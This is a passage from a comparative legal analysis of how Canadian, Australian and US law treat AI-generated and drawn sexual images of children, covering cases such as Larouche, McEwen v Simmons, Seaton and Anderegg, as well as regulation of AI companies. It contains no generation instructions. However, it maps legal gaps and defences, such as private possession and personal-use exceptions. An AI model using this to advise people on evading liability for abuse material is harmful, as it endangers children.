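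This defence may matter more to AI developers than to artists. It applies to every offence in the section, including making, which the English defence of legitimate reason for indecent photographs does not cover. A company that tested whether its model could produce illegal images might argue that the work had a scientific purpose and, if it controlled and deleted the results, posed no undue risk. The argument is plausible, but the company would need a court to accept it after the testing was done, without the advance authorisation that British ministers can now give.

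### Whether an AI image is the user's own creation

Childlight, the research institute that compared five countries' laws, notes that the Code does not specifically ban AI-generated material but that the Supreme Court's broad reading covers it. Childlight lists personal use as a remaining exception. How far that exception protects someone who uses an image generator depends mainly on the words "created by the accused alone".

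In the user's favour, "alone" most naturally means without other people. Companies also make pencils, cameras and drawing programs, and nobody would call the manufacturer a co-author of the sketch. The user of a generator decides what to ask for, and usually no other person chooses or sees that particular picture. The reasons for the exception also apply to some extent, because someone who puts a private fantasy into words and keeps the resulting picture is expressing a thought, much like someone who draws it. If the law should not favour skilled artists over clumsy ones, it is not obvious why it should protect only people who can draw.

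The argument against applying the exception to generated images is partly that the user supplies too little of the picture. The majority described the exception as protecting expression "created through the efforts of a single individual". Someone drawing with a pencil has to produce the face, pose, setting and style, but a one-line request leaves them to a model trained on other people's pictures. The majority also justified the exception partly on the ground that nobody exploits children in making such material, whereas the training pictures may include photographs of real children.

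The user's lack of control also weakens the majority's reasoning about risk. The majority did not expect a private drawing to change its creator's attitudes much, because the idea had come from the creator. A generator can return things the user had not imagined, in any quantity, so in that respect using one is closer to searching for pictures than to drawing them. This is probably the best argument against extending the exception, because it concerns why the majority thought the risk was small and not just the meaning of one word.

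The accused must also be the only one who holds the picture. If a company's server generates the image and stores a copy, the company holds it too. A user could argue that a diary stays private when its author keeps it in an online account, but this argument is weaker if the company's staff review images or its terms allow it to train new models on them. A person who runs a downloaded model on their own computer avoids this problem, but not the dispute about who created the image.

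Much would depend on how the image was made. A defendant who sketched a scene by hand and used AI only to colour it would have a good claim to be its sole creator, while one who typed a short request into a commercial service would have a much weaker one. Someone who downloaded an add-on that another person had trained specifically for illegal images would struggle to argue that nobody else had contributed.

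The wording of the exception does not exclude pictures of real people, so a private sketch of a real child might fall within it. It is less clear whether the exception covers an image edited from a photograph of a real child, because the accused may not have created everything in the image and the child, unlike an invented character, has an interest in it.

The exception would not protect a company that operates a generator, because it covers only the person who creates and keeps the material and does not extend to sending an image to somebody else. The prosecution would still have to prove that the company had the guilty state of mind the offence requires. That would be difficult if one illegal image got past reasonable safeguards, but easier if the company knew that its service regularly produced such images and carried on.

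### Sentences in AI cases

In April 2023, the Court of Quebec sentenced Steven Larouche, a 61-year-old from Sherbrooke, for making such material with deepfake technology (*R. c. Larouche*, 2023). As far as the judge knew, it was the first such sentence in Canada. Larouche had pleaded guilty to possessing more than 545,000 illegal files, making some available to others and producing over 86,000 by face-swapping. The number of separate works he produced was smaller, because the files included seven videos and the software split each second of video into 15 to 30 still images.

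The prosecution asked for six years for the production offence, arguing that the technology required an exceptional deterrent. The defence suggested 20 months because no child had been abused again to make the files. Judge Benoit Gagnon imposed 42 months. He declined to treat deepfakes with special severity, since a court cannot impose a disproportionate sentence just to deter others. He also refused to treat them leniently, because the children's images and sexual integrity had been violated again, even without new physical abuse. He added 54 months for possession and 30 months for distribution to run at the same time, for a total of eight years before credit for time already spent in custody.

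The judge also pointed out that each new file had its own digital fingerprint. Police could no longer find it by hash matching, which searches for the fingerprint of the original.

The Court of Quebec did not discuss the personal-use exception, even though nothing showed that Larouche had shared the deepfakes or meant to. This is weak evidence of how the exception applies to AI, because Larouche had pleaded guilty and the judge only had to decide the sentence. Larouche had also made the deepfakes from existing recordings of abused children, which made it very hard to claim that he had created them alone.

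In other cases the images showed no real child. CIRICS's *9 months in prison at home* reports that Marc-Antoine Charlebois, a 25-year-old from Drummondville, Quebec, had 235 AI-made files. The judge noted that they depicted no real person and sentenced him to nine months, to be served at home. In Alberta, a man pleaded guilty to possessing more than 4,000 images, some of them anime. According to the case summary in NCPAC's *R v Hijazi* (2025), the judge considered possessing computer-generated images grave, but counted the man's youth, clean record and early guilty plea in his favour. A judge might still consider the absence of a real child in sentencing, although it makes no difference to guilt.

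More rulings are likely. Global News' *Calgary man accused of possessing thousands of A.I. child pornography images* describes several charges involving AI in Alberta over about 18 months. According to the University of Oxford's *AI Justice Atlas* (2026), the Supreme Court said in 2025 that deepfakes were "a present and growing danger for children worldwide". That remark gives some indication of the Court's attitude, but it does not settle how the law treats a private image of an invented child.

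Judges briefly had more freedom over sentences than they have now. In October 2025, the Supreme Court of Canada's *Québec (Procureur général) c. Senneville* (2025) struck down the one-year minimum sentences for possession and access. In July 2026, Quebec's Court of Appeal struck down the minimum for distribution in the case of a man with an intellectual disability. CityNews' *Mandatory minimum for child sex abuse material is unconstitutional, says Quebec court* (2026) reports that the judges also considered a hypothetical offender with similar limitations who had shared ten pictures of teenagers posing alone.

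The *Protecting Victims Act* restored the minimum sentences on 18 July 2026, but a judge may now impose a shorter sentence if the minimum would be grossly disproportionate. The same minimums apply to a drawing as to a photograph of abuse. A person convicted over a few cartoons would therefore have to persuade the judge that a year in prison, or six months under the simpler procedure, was grossly disproportionate and not just harsh.

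## Australia: appearance decides, and duties reach the makers of models

Australian federal law, like Canada's, applies one definition to photographs, AI images and drawings. It has no exception for pictures that someone makes alone and keeps private, although most of its offences require using the internet. Alongside the criminal law, a regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, enforces rules for companies that run image generators and for websites where people share AI models. In November 2026 Parliament passed a law that will replace many of those rules with a general duty of care.

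### The federal definition

The definition of "child abuse material" in the Australian Government's *Criminal Code Act 1995* (2026) covers pictures of a real person or "a representation of a person" who is, or appears to be, under 18. A picture qualifies if it shows that person in a sexual pose, engaged in sexual activity, or in the presence of someone who is. It also qualifies if its dominant characteristic is the depiction, for a sexual purpose, of a minor's sexual organs or anal region, or a girl's breasts. The definition also covers written descriptions, non-sexual cruelty and childlike sex dolls. A 2019 bill replaced references to "child pornography material" with this term in several federal Acts, according to an explanatory memorandum from the Australian Government.

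Because a "representation of a person" is enough, prosecutors do not have to show that a real child exists or that the image looks like a photograph. Australian courts therefore need no equivalent of the British print test. Appearing to be under 18 satisfies the age test, so a caption giving a character's age as 25 does little to protect an artist who has drawn her as a 13-year-old.

The words "sexual pose" make the definition wider than its equivalents for drawings in Canada and England. Even a drawing that is only suggestive may be illegal if reasonable persons would regard it as offensive in all the circumstances, a condition that applies to every kind of child abuse material except dolls. The Code lists three matters that a court must take into account:

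- the standards of morality, decency and propriety that reasonable adults generally accept
- any literary, artistic or educational merit
- the general character of the material, including whether it is medical, legal or scientific

Artistic merit is therefore part of the definition and not a separate defence. This helps defendants, because the prosecution has to prove the material is offensive. But merit is only one consideration, and a court could accept that a drawing has some artistic value and still find it offensive.

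Australian states also make criminal law, and their definitions vary. The New South Wales *Crimes Act 1900*, published on AustLII, covers a person who "is, appears to be or is implied to be, a child", and Mondaq's *What is the meaning of child abuse material* gives the age limit as under 16. A drawn character who looks 17 could therefore fall under federal law but not the state definition. The reverse can happen when a caption gives an adult-looking character's age as 14. The caption implies that she is a child, which is enough in New South Wales, but the federal Code uses "implied" only for written descriptions, so a federal prosecutor might have to rely on the caption instead of the picture.

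### Offences and defences

Most of the federal offences involve a "carriage service", which in practice usually means the internet.

| Conduct | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|
| Using the internet to access, send, publish, advertise or solicit child abuse material | 15 years |
| Possessing files obtained or accessed through the internet | 15 years |
| Possessing, producing, supplying or obtaining material for use in an online offence | 15 years |
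| Creating, running or promoting an online service with the intention that people use it for any of the above | 20 years |
| Committing any of the 15-year offences on three or more occasions, each involving two or more people | 30 years |

For the basic online offence, the prosecution must prove that the accused intended the act and was reckless about whether the material was child abuse material. Someone who receives an illegal picture from an online generator has caused it to be sent over the internet, whether or not they save it. The offence also covers soliciting, so the request itself might be an offence, though a court would have to decide whether a person can solicit material from a program.

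The possession offence should not apply to pictures that someone makes entirely on their own computer with a downloaded model, because those pictures did not come through the internet. However, once prosecutors prove that a person possessed illegal files, the Code presumes that the files came through the internet unless the defendant proves otherwise. The defendant would then have to prove that they made the pictures themselves, which is an unattractive defence if state law punishes making or possessing them anyway.

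The Code has no general defence for private use. It protects conduct that benefits the public, but only for law enforcement, monitoring compliance with the law, the administration of justice, and research that the minister responsible for the federal police has approved in writing. It also protects people who develop content filters in good faith under one of the eSafety Commissioner's codes or standards. A company generating illegal images to test its own model would probably need one of these defences. The filter defence may not cover testing that goes beyond building a filter.

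### *McEwen v Simmons*

The best-known Australian ruling on cartoons concerns Alan John McEwen, a Sydney man who had sexual cartoons on his computer of figures modelled on the children in *The Simpsons*. In February 2008 a magistrate convicted him of two offences, which Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Bizarre Australian Criminal Cases* identifies as possessing child pornography under New South Wales law and using his computer to access it under the federal Code. McEwen appealed to the New South Wales Supreme Court, where Justice Michael Adams heard the case.

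Both offences depended on whether the cartoons depicted a "person". According to Chortle's *Simpsons cartoon 'is child porn'* (2008), the defence argued that the characters clearly departed from the human form. In an account quoted by the German digital-rights writer Beckedahl, the judge noted that the figures had only four digits on each hand and faces unlike human ones. But he found other parts of their anatomy evidently human, as the Australian news site Crikey reported.

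Justice Adams held that "person" included fictional or imaginary characters under both the state and the federal law. A figure did not stop being a person just because it differed from a realistic human being in some respects. The words "in some respects" suggest that a sufficiently inhuman figure might fall outside the law, but do not define the limit. A typical anime character, with large eyes and simplified features, is arguably closer to a human being than the figures in this case. An animal that walks upright and talks would be harder to classify.

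NetFamilyNews' *Oz landmark child porn ruling* relays a BBC report that he said the legislation was meant to stop the exploitation and abuse of real children. He still thought that cartoons of this kind could "fuel demand for material that does involve the abuse of children".

The appeal failed, and the magistrate's sentence stood. The Irish Examiner's *Simpsons-style cartoon is child porn* reports a fine of A$3,000 and a two-year good behaviour bond for each offence. Comics Beat's *The Simpsons are people in Australia* (2008) puts the maximum for the federal offence at the time at ten years, so the sentence was very lenient by comparison.

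The American law professor Turley (2008), in *Simpsons Sex Scandal*, called the decision surprising, and Beckedahl asked whether a tasteless collage could justify a conviction. The ruling is easier to defend as a reading of the word "person" than as an account of harm. Most viewers would describe Bart Simpson as a boy, and it would be odd if an artist could avoid the law by drawing a child with too few fingers. The claim about demand needs more support, because it assumes that people who look at cartoons will go on to want photographs of abuse, a link researchers have found hard to establish. That link seems particularly doubtful for a crude parody of a television comedy, whose audience may well include people who just found it funny.

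Al-Alosi's objection to punishing private creations might not have helped McEwen, because he had downloaded the cartoons. The ruling does not strictly bind judges in other states, but the federal Code's phrase "a representation of a person" readily supports the judge's interpretation, and a defendant who relied on McEwen's argument today would probably lose.

A man named Milner received a heavier sentence in a later Queensland case. He was given 12 months in prison, wholly suspended, and had to register as a sex offender, according to Anime News Network's *Australian sentenced for cartoon child pornography* (2010). A local newspaper attributed the severity to an earlier case against him, in 2003, over 59 sexual images of real children. The two sentences are therefore a poor guide to what a first offender would receive for cartoons alone, especially since the federal maximum has risen to 15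 years.

AI images have not required a new definition. In 2024 courts in Tasmania and Victoria jailed men in cases involving AI-generated material.

### What the eSafety standard requires of AI companies

The criminal offences mainly concern people who act deliberately or recklessly, but the eSafety Commissioner's rules also apply to companies that fail to take precautions. In March 2023 industry bodies submitted draft codes, which the Commissioner refused to register because they did not protect the community adequately, according to a release carried by Medianet (2024). The Commissioner then wrote two mandatory standards. The one that matters for image generators covers "designated internet services", a broad category that includes many apps and websites. It took effect on 22 December 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued eSafety Commissioner regulatory guidance for compliance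 with Online Safety Industry Standard*.

A fact sheet from the eSafety Commissioner (2024) defines two types of AI business that the standard covers:

- A **high impact generative AI service** lets users generate material online without "sufficient controls to reduce the risk" of certain synthetic material. That material is anything that would receive an X18+ rating, Australia's category for explicit adult films, or that the classification scheme would refuse to rate.
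- A **model distribution platform** makes machine learning models available and lets users upload their own.

The first definition depends on a service's safeguards as well as on what its model can do. Two companies offering the same model could have different obligations if only one had effective filters. This rewards a company for adding safeguards, but the company must judge whether its controls are "sufficient" before it knows which duties apply.

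The definition of a model distribution platform has a narrower gap. A company that publishes only its own model weights on its own website does not seem to qualify, even if thousands of people download them, because it does not let users upload models. Only the criminal law, not the standard, governs what people do at home with a model they have downloaded.

#### How drawings come within the standard

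The standard regulates class 1A and class 1B material. HSF Kramer's *New online safety codes require age verification for explicit content* (2025) describes these classes as mainly illegal content, including child sexual abuse material, pro-terror content and extreme violence. Class 1 covers all material that has been refused a rating under the national classification scheme, or would be if submitted.

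The classification scheme refuses offensive depictions of anyone who is, or appears to be, under 18, and it does not exempt drawings. A service that lets users generate sexual anime of childlike characters must therefore address that risk, even if it blocks every photorealistic image of a child. Because the high impact category also refers to X18+ material, a generator of adult pornography can fall into it too if it lacks adequate controls.

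#### Duties and enforcement

Designated internet services must have policies against misuse. Under the eSafety Commissioner's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024), the Commissioner can also demand documents about a company's risk assessments and require reports on whether particular safeguards are technically feasible. Providers must notify the Commissioner about changes to features that affect the generation of high impact material. *eSafety mandates file scanning technology, but offers flexibility* (How) reports that the standards require generative AI providers to scan for and remove child sexual abuse material, although the Commissioner changed parts of the draft after objections about privacy and security.

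A company cannot avoid these duties by operating from abroad. According to Dundas Lawyers, a service is exempt only if none of its material is accessible to, or delivered to, users in Australia. In September 2025 the Commissioner formally warned a British company that ran "nudify" services, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. The company later blocked Australian users, which protected people in Australia but did not by itself change what the services offered elsewhere.

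The eSafety Commissioner's later *Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code (Class 1C and Class 2 Material)* (2025) also applies to AI services and model distribution platforms. It is mainly about keeping children away from lawful pornography, so it adds little to the rules on illegal images.

### Tools made to generate illegal images

Australia has no specific offence, like the new British one, of making or possessing an image generator for child abuse material. Kate Chaney, an independent federal MP, proposed one on 28 July 2025 (Kate Chaney MP, *Private Member's Bill cracks down on AI tools*, 2025). Her bill would punish downloading or supplying such tools, and collecting data to train them, with up to 15 years in prison.

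Chaney's main concern was that offenders could avoid possessing illegal images. SBS reported that she told ABC Radio offenders were training tools on images of children, deleting the images, and generating them again whenever they wanted. The federal police officers' association (AFPA, 2025) supported her and noted that current law did not explicitly ban downloading or using these generators.

Reports differ on how much the ban would cover. Cyber Daily says it would cover applications "capable of" creating child abuse material, which could include many ordinary image models. Nicola Henry, in *This country is banning ‘nudify’ apps. How will it actually work?*, describes a ban on tools whose sole or dominant purpose is to create such material. Chaney's public comments support the narrower version. That version would be easier on general-purpose developers than the British offence, which applies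 even if making illegal images is not a tool's main use. It would also be easier to evade, because a seller could advertise a specially trained model as a tool for lawful adult pornography.

Henry also writes that developing, hosting and promoting these tools was not illegal in Australia, which seems too broad. The 20-year offence in the Criminal Code already applies to anyone who creates, maintains or promotes an online service intending people to use it for child abuse material offences. A website built to sell such images on request could fall within it. The gap is clearer for a model file kept on a private computer, or a service whose owner did not intend the misuse.

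Some model files are arguably already child abuse material, because the Code defines "depict" to include containing "data from which a visual image (whether still or moving) can be generated". Those words fit an ordinary image file, which a computer turns into one fixed picture. They could also describe a small add-on trained to reproduce abuse images of one child. Taken literally, they might even cover any general model capable of producing an illegal picture, but Parliament probably did not mean to make every copy of such a model illegal. Chaney and the police association both treated the tools as something existing law did not cover.

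The bill had made little progress by April 2026, when the OECD's *Criminal Code Amendment (Using Technology to Generate Child Abuse Material) Bill 2025* (2026) still listed it as proposed. Henry reported in September 2025 that the government had not adopted the bill and preferred to put responsibility on technology companies.

### The new duty of care

The government's approach became law on 25 November 2026, when Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Bill. Biometric Update's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care with fines tied to global revenue* reports fines of up to 5% of a company's global turnover or A$109 million, whichever is higher. People will also be able to sue companies directly. Goel (2026), in *Australia's new digital law could cost Big Tech billions*, lists child sexual exploitation among the harms that companies must address and says they will have to submit risk assessments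 at least once a year.

The powers against nudify services are already in effect. According to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*, the Commissioner can issue removal and blocking notices for apps and websites used or designed mainly to generate fake nudes. A general image generator misused by a small share of its users would probably fall outside this power, though not outside the wider duty.

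That duty starts in 2027 and replaces the existing codes, according to The Straits Times' *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content*. Until then, the 2024 standard still applies to AI services and model distribution platforms. The industry group DIGI complained that the new law was too vague for businesses to know how to comply. The change also replaces definitions written specifically for AI companies with a duty that covers almost every kind of online service.

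The Australian Government's September 2026 exposure draft, *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), would have removed the Criminal Code defence for developing content filters, because that defence refers to codes and standards that the new law abolishes. Parliament amended the bill after that draft. If this part survived, developers who handle illegal images to improve a filter will need another defence, such as approved research. The draft also let the Commissioner use fake accounts to generate material with AI systems, but only where producing it was not a crime. That would apparently prevent even the regulator from testing a generator by deliberately producing child abuse material.

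## United States: no child, no child pornography, unless obscene

Under the First Amendment, Congress and the states can ban sexual images of real children outright, but they cannot simply extend that ban to drawings, as Canada and Australia have done. If an image shows no real child, prosecutors generally have to prove that it is obscene. Even an obscene image may be legal to keep at home, and in August 2026 a federal appeals court applied that rule to photorealistic AI images.

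### Obscenity and private possession

The First Amendment does not protect obscenity, but the legal meaning of the word is narrow. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), a prosecutor must establish three things:

- The average person, judging by community standards, would think the work as a whole appeals to a prurient (shameful or unhealthy) interest in sex.
- The work shows or describes sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and the law specifies which conduct counts.
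- The work as a whole has no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

The defence lawyers Hall and Carpenter (2026) explain in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that jurors apply local standards to the first two parts of the obscenity test but not to the third. The same picture could therefore be obscene in one district and legal in another, which is awkward for a company that offers one image generator nationwide. Courts can overrule a jury if the material is plainly not obscene.

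In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), four years before *Miller*, the Supreme Court held that people may keep obscene material at home. Police had found three reels of obscene film in a man's house. The Court ruled that the state may not control what someone reads or watches alone at home, and rejected Georgia's argument that it was entitled to protect the man's mind from the effects of obscenity.

Later rulings kept this right narrow. Several, listed in the recent appeals court opinion that Law.co published as *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), held that it does not cover selling obscene material, carrying it between states, or importing it for private use. *Stanley* itself left open whether the government might have compelling reasons to ban possession of some kinds of material.

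### Images of real children

In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court created a separate rule for sexual images of real children. New York had prosecuted a man under a law that did not require obscenity, after he sold two films of young boys to an undercover officer. The Court upheld the law because of the harm to the children. Such films are a permanent record of abuse, their circulation makes the harm worse, and their sale gives producers a reason to abuse more children. The Court thought any value they had was minimal.

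*Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) extended this rule to private possession. Police had found four photographs in the defendant's home, and he relied on *Stanley*. The Court replied that Ohio was trying to protect the children in such pictures by destroying the market for them, not to control his mind, and that the state could reasonably punish buyers as well as sellers. The Court added that offenders use these images to seduce other children. This reason could also apply to a picture of an invented child, but the rest of the ruling depended on real victims.

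### What the Supreme Court struck down in 2002

The Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1996 extended the federal ban to any picture that "is, or appears to be, of a minor" engaged in sexually explicit conduct. It also covered sexual images presented as if they showed a minor. A trade association for the adult entertainment industry challenged both provisions, and the Supreme Court struck them down in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*.

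The association did not challenge a third provision, which covered innocent pictures of real children altered to look sexual. The Court did not rule on it, but remarked that such images affect the interests of real children and are in that sense closer to the films in *Ferber*.

The government could not defend the Act as an obscenity law, because Congress had not tried to follow the *Miller* test. It could not rely on *Ferber* or *Osborne* either, because those cases concerned the children used to make the material. It offered four other reasons for banning what the Court called virtual child pornography.

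| Government's argument | Court's answer |
|---|---|
| Offenders can use virtual images to seduce children | The government cannot ban material for adults just because children may get hold of it |
| The images whet offenders' appetites and encourage abuse | A tendency to encourage crime is not enough, and the government had shown only a remote connection to abuse |
| A ban would help eliminate the market for real images | This is implausible, because if the two kinds were interchangeable, producers would switch to virtual images and avoid the risk of prosecution for abusing children |
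| Realistic virtual images make it harder to prosecute people for real ones | The government cannot ban legal images because they resemble illegal ones |

A year earlier, in *Sharpe*, the Supreme Court of Canada had considered several of the same arguments and upheld Canada's ban. The courts disagreed mainly about how much evidence a government needs. The Canadian judges accepted a reasoned apprehension of harm, while the American majority required a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between virtual images and abuse.

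Two justices thought that better technology might strengthen the government's fourth argument. Justice Clarence Thomas, who agreed with the result, suggested that the government might have a compelling interest in regulating a narrow category of lawful images if defendants could escape conviction by claiming that images of real children were virtual. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who dissented in part, expected technology to make the ban on pornography made with real children almost impossible to enforce. Neither concern applies to cartoons, because nobody mistakes them for photographs of real children.

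### Congress's reply in 2003

Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003, which treated realistic images and obscene ones differently. For realistic images, it narrowed the definition of child pornography. According to the North Dakota Legislative Council's *Artificial Intelligence and Sexual Exploitation* (2026), a memorandum for state legislators, the federal definition now covers images made using a real minor, computer-generated images that are "indistinguishable" from a real minor, and images altered to show an identifiable minor. Prosecutors do not have to prove obscenity for any of the three. A typical drawing or anime image falls outside the "indistinguishable" category because it does not look real.

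In its report on the bill, which Hall and Carpenter quote, the Senate committee explained that prosecutors could establish their basic case under this definition by showing that the child in an image looked virtually indistinguishable from a real one. The defendant then had a complete defence if he could show that nobody had used an actual minor to produce the image. The committee did not expect many defendants to succeed, because it thought that entirely virtual images were prohibitively expensive to make and would remain so for the foreseeable future.

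Image generators have made that assumption obsolete. Someone who made a picture with AI may have the files to prove it, so the defence could succeed in the cases that now worry investigators. Defendants could also challenge the definition on constitutional grounds if prosecutors apply it to a wholly synthetic image, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that resemblance to illegal material was not enough to justify a ban. The new wording covers far fewer images than "appears to be", but it still depends on resemblance.

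Congress created a new offence for obscene images in section 1466A of title 18 of the United States Code. It covers "a visual depiction of any kind, including a drawing, cartoon, sculpture, or painting", and expressly does not require the minor shown to exist. Subsection (a) punishes producing, distributing or receiving such an image, or possessing it with intent to distribute. Subsection (b) punishes simple possession.

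Section 1466A gives prosecutors two ways to prove that an image is illegal. The first limb requires that the image show a minor engaged in sexually explicit conduct and be obscene. The second requires that it show what is or appears to be a minor engaged in one of a shorter list of acts, such as sexual intercourse, and lack serious value. The second limb uses only the last part of the *Miller* test, so prosecutors do not have to prove that the image appeals to a prurient interest or is patently offensive.

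### How courts have applied the law to drawings

Each federal appeals court's rulings bind only the trial courts in its own circuit, which is usually a region. Two of these courts have upheld the first limb. In *United States v. Whorley* (2008), which involved cartoons, the Fourth Circuit held that *Stanley* did not stop the government from regulating the movement of obscene material through interstate commerce. In *United States v. Buie* (2019), the Eighth Circuit rejected a challenge to the simple possession offence as a whole, because the offence applies only to obscene images.

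In *United States v. Handley* (2008), a federal trial judge in Iowa found the second limb unconstitutionally broad because it could punish images that were not obscene. That ruling does not bind other courts, but it makes charges under the second limb riskier for prosecutors than charges under the first.

The Eighth Circuit considered drawings again in the case of Eddie Seaton, a police officer in Little Rock, Arkansas. In December 2019, officers found three sexually explicit anime images of minors on his home computer. A forensic search also recovered about 300 CSAM images from the part of the hard drive that holds deleted files. A jury convicted him of receiving the obscene anime images and possessing child pornography. His seven-year prison sentence covered both offences, so it is weak evidence of the likely sentence for cartoons alone.

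In *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025), Seaton argued that his conviction for the anime images violated the First Amendment because the images showed no real child. Three Eighth Circuit judges disagreed, because the First Amendment does not protect obscenity, whether the children in it are real or fictional. They thought a reasonable jury could find the images patently offensive and unlike the literary works and films he had cited.

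His lawyers, Hall and Carpenter, asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. They argued that a cartoon figure is not a "person", and that the clause that does not require the minor to exist merely spares prosecutors from identifying a real child. This is hard to reconcile with a statute that expressly mentions cartoons. They also asked how anyone could determine the age of a character who might be an adult with a youthful face, or part alien. That question is reasonable for borderline characters, but it would not help someone whose pictures plainly showed children.

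Their argument about obscenity is more persuasive. They expect almost any jury to find a sexual picture of a child offensive, whether or not the child is real. If so, the government can prosecute as obscene much of what *Free Speech Coalition* protected. The test for serious value gives some protection to a novel, film or long comic, but much less to a single picture from an image generator, which has no story and often no artistic purpose the user could explain to a jury.

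On 20 April 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. This does not mean that it agreed with the Eighth Circuit. The Eighth Circuit's opinion is also unpublished, so it carries less weight as precedent.

The case fits a wider pattern. Kinsley (2026), in *The Myth Revisited*, examined obscenity prosecutions from 2015 to 2025 and found that federal charges against producers of adult pornography had almost disappeared. Federal prosecutors now mainly add obscenity charges to child pornography cases. Someone who collects only drawings may therefore face a lower risk of prosecution than the statute's wording suggests, but that lower risk depends on prosecutors' priorities and offers no legal protection.

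### The Anderegg case

Seaton was convicted of receiving anime images, so the court did not have to consider the right to keep obscene material at home. That right was central to the case of Steven Anderegg, a software engineer from Holmen, Wisconsin.

*United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (Lee, 2026) sets out the government's allegations, which the court had to accept as true for the appeal. In October 2023, Meta reported that an Instagram user had sent what appeared to be AI-generated sexual images of children to a minor's account. Investigators traced the account to Anderegg and concluded that he had made photorealistic images with a text-to-image model on his own laptop. The Independent reported that his devices held more than 13,000 AI-generated images, many of which allegedly showed child sexual abuse.

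When the Justice Department announced the charges, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said that "CSAM generated by AI is still CSAM". But prosecutors relied on obscenity law rather than the "indistinguishable" definition of child pornography. They charged Anderegg with producing, distributing, and possessing obscene images of minors, and with transferring them to a minor under 16. They conceded that the images did not show an actual child and that they could not link the images to one.

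The trial judge, James Peterson, dismissed the possession charge but not the others. The government appealed, and on 25 August 2026 three judges of the Seventh Circuit unanimously upheld the dismissal.

#### Why the possession charge failed

The government first tried to distinguish the case from *Stanley* by pointing out that Anderegg's laptop had crossed state lines and that he had downloaded the image model from the internet. The judges were not persuaded, because the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The link to interstate commerce matters mainly because it gives Congress the power to pass such a law. The government also conceded that it would rely only on possession in the home to prove this charge.

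Its second argument was that *Stanley* covers only obscene material about adults. The judges found no basis for this limit, because the 1969 decision depended on where the man kept the films, not on what they showed.

The remaining question was whether realistic AI images should come under *Osborne*, which allows a ban on possession at home. *Osborne* did not directly apply because no real child was involved. The government argued that it still had a compelling interest in protecting children, citing grooming, the normalisation of abuse, the market for real images, and the difficulty of proving that an image is real. The judges held that the Supreme Court had rejected all four arguments in 2002.

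*Free Speech Coalition* had left the government free to return with better evidence, but the judges said government lawyers had merely repeated their old arguments. The court's own brief look at the research was inconclusive. In a 2021 report, the U.S. Sentencing Commission found that 43.9% of people sentenced for possessing child pornography had engaged in aggravating conduct before or during the offence. But in 2012 the Commission had reported that viewing such material does not by itself appear to cause people to commit sex offences. Both findings mainly concern images of real children, so they are weak evidence about people who look only at synthetic ones.

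The judges' use of the 2002 decision is the most debatable part of their reasoning. That decision protected images that were not obscene, partly because the government cannot suppress lawful speech to get at unlawful speech. Anderegg's images were allegedly obscene, and distributing obscene images is illegal. The Supreme Court could decide that a weaker reason is enough to ban possession of obscene images than to ban images that the First Amendment fully protects. A lower court would find that harder to do, because *Stanley* protects obscene material in the home even though it is unprotected elsewhere.

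#### Why the other charges remain

The Seventh Circuit considered only the possession charge. Sending images to somebody else falls outside *Stanley*, which gives no right to distribute obscene material.

The production charge is less straightforward. Anderegg claimed a right to produce obscene material at home as well as to possess it, but Peterson refused to dismiss the production count. The federal offence does not require the maker to share the result, and a right to keep obscene images does not automatically include a right to make them. Still, it would be odd if someone could legally keep a picture at home but go to prison for making it there. A court that took privacy at home seriously might have to address this in a case where the defendant had sent nothing to anyone.

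Unlike *Stanley*, Canada's personal-use exception covers making as well as possessing, but only for material the accused created alone. In the United States, *Stanley* can protect possession of an obscene picture that somebody else drew, but prosecutors may be able to charge the owner with receiving it. If the owner made it, they can charge production. The right to possess obscene images of invented children therefore offers much less protection in practice than it seems to.

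Like the Canadian exception, it does not protect a company that sends images from its servers to customers, although a prosecutor would still have to prove that the company acted knowingly. It is most likely to benefit someone running a downloaded model on a private computer.

#### The request for guidance

The judges admitted to "some misgivings" about applying a 2002 decision to current technology, but said only the Supreme Court could change it. Judge Lee, joined by Judge Kolar, wrote separately to say lower courts would benefit from further guidance in a suitable case. They recalled the predictions of Thomas and O'Connor, and cited experts who thought the technology might now have reached the point the two had predicted.

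The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which runs the national reporting line, received about 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023, according to *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences* (2026), an article from NAAG, the association of state attorneys general. The North Dakota Legislative Council gives figures of 67,000 for 2024 and 1.5 million for 2025. These counts include failed attempts to generate images and files that users uploaded. They reflect a heavier workload for investigators, but they don't measure how many new synthetic images exist. Nor do they measure how often a defendant has escaped conviction by claiming that a real photograph was AI-generated, which is the figure Thomas's argument depends on.

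Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, also called on the Supreme Court to clarify the law. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a rehearing or a petition to the Supreme Court in the case.

For now, the Seventh Circuit's ruling binds federal trial courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. It does not directly contradict *Buie*, because the Eighth Circuit was asked to strike down the possession offence entirely, while the Seventh Circuit ruled only on Anderegg's own situation. The table sets out federal law.

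| Kind of image | Must prosecutors prove obscenity? | Is it legal to keep at home? |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a real child | No | No |
| Altered image of an identifiable child | No | No, although the Supreme Court has not ruled on this category |
| Photorealistic synthetic image | Not under the "indistinguishable" definition, but that is open to challenge; yes under the first limb of section 1466A | Yes in the Seventh Circuit, at least if prosecutors rely on obscenity law |
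| Drawn depiction | Yes under the first limb of section 1466A | Probably, if courts elsewhere follow the Seventh Circuit |

Federal appeals courts have consistently treated altered images of identifiable children as child pornography. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 added offences for publishing intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI fakes, with higher maximum sentences if the person is a minor. The Act does not cover invented children, because they are not identifiable people.

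### Whether training data gives a synthetic image a victim

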